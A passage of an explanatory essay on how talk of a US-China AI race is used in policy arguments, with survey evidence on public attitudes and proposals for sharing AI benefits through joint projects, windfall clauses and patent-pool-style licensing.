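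The submission also defined "freedom of intelligence" as the freedom to use and benefit from AGI. OpenAI wanted to protect this freedom from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy", so it treated American regulation, as well as China, as a threat to abundance. On copyright, OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could use all the data and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, thought OpenAI's legal position was defensible but objected to the suggestion that authoritarians would conquer America unless the government accepted that position.

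The submission contains a reason to think that abundance would spread without an American victory. OpenAI wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If that continued, a task that costs $100 today would cost 10 cents in three years. Poor countries would soon be able to afford today's best AI, whoever was building the newest model. OpenAI ended by describing its mission as ensuring that AI "benefits everyone", although it had proposed barring China and its close partners from "democratic AI".

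Other companies and politicians make similar arguments. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on testing powerful models, paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning that people should accept risks to privacy and security now because a lasting lead will later let their country impose rules from a position of strength.

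Promised benefits, like the race with China, can be used to justify what AI companies ask for. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the industry, point to Eric Schmidt's argument that data centres are worth the harm they do to the climate because AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Such a claim is hard to test because the harm comes before any benefit. The companies may sincerely believe it, and some of their requests, such as more power lines, could be good policy anyway. But those requests can be justified without the race with China, and the race does little to justify the others.

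### What talk of a race does

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both an AI race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

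An article in Transformer, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives some evidence for this. China's AI+ Initiative, its main AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. In the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore" paths to general AI. It also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported some of the institutions that shaped the American view of the race.

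The AI race with China is better described as overstated than as fiction. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Their efforts to get American chips show that they are competing. But planning to use AI throughout the economy is different from planning to dominate other countries with it, and China could start planning for dominance because it believes America has. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks such language deepens mistrust just when cooperation is most needed.

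There is less evidence about how the framing affects the public. A 2018 American survey experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested this. Some participants read an article urging the United States to stay ahead of China, others read a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and others read an appeal to common humanity. All of them then rated two statements, one in favor of investing more in military AI even if it made the race worse, and one in favor of cooperating with China even if the United States lost some advantages.

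On average, Americans weakly agreed with both cooperation and more investment in military AI, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured the investment. Those who had read about the danger of war favoured cooperation over military investment, while the other groups rated the two about equally. Many people apparently don't see military strength and cooperation as opposites, although the survey is eight years old and measured opinions right after people had done the reading.

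A survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain prefer international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents prefer national regulation, and Americans have no clear preference. Shared rules therefore have the least public support in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most. Students at elite Chinese universities lean towards thinking that safe AI requires cooperation with the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*. But they ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several possible causes of human extinction, so Tegmark's hope that fear of uncontrolled AI will restrain both countries may be premature.

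In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci says Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but he thinks it is unrealistic to call China a grave danger and expect it to negotiate. He suggests starting instead from what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they limited nuclear arms.

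### Sharing without a winner

Under some proposals, rivals would build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, but ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer precedent because its members include the United States, China and Russia. It has survived wars and sanctions among its members. It is also very late, and its managers now expect research to begin in 2034. Governments can tolerate the delay because nobody expects ITER to give one country power over another soon. A joint AI project would need members to trust each other with dangerous capabilities and to agree on who could switch the system off. It would also put enormous power in one organisation.

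An earlier attempt to share nuclear technology, which did confer such power, failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Joint research on safety requires less trust. American and Chinese researchers kept working together on AI governance as cooperation between their governments collapsed, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Such research can reduce the danger of AI, but it doesn't distribute the benefits.

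A company or government could instead promise to share the benefits whoever wins. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies have little to lose by promising this while such profits are unlikely, but would have a strong reason to escape the promise if the profits arrived. States have the same problem on a larger scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit-sharing among the ways to make an AI project less like a race, but argues that only soft commitments are possible because hard ones are probably technically infeasible. A rival has limited reason to stop racing in return for a promise that nobody can enforce.

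Sharing finished inventions is easier than sharing power over future ones. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates licences that let generic manufacturers make patented drugs for poorer countries. In those countries, a year's supply of a modern three-drug HIV pill now costs less than $50. The licences don't require a government to support anyone's foreign policy, but the pool depends on patent holders agreeing to take part, and its licences leave out some middle-income countries.

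The coalition could do something similar with AI by licensing vaccines, medicines and seeds to every country while keeping its conditions on chips and the most capable models, which have military uses. It would lose part of the incentive in step 4, though medicine was never a strong bargaining tool. Sharing these products would also be safer than sharing the models that designed them, because a model that can design a vaccine might also be able to design a pathogen. Poor countries would still depend on others for the newest AI, and somebody would have to pay for the factories, nurses and clinics.
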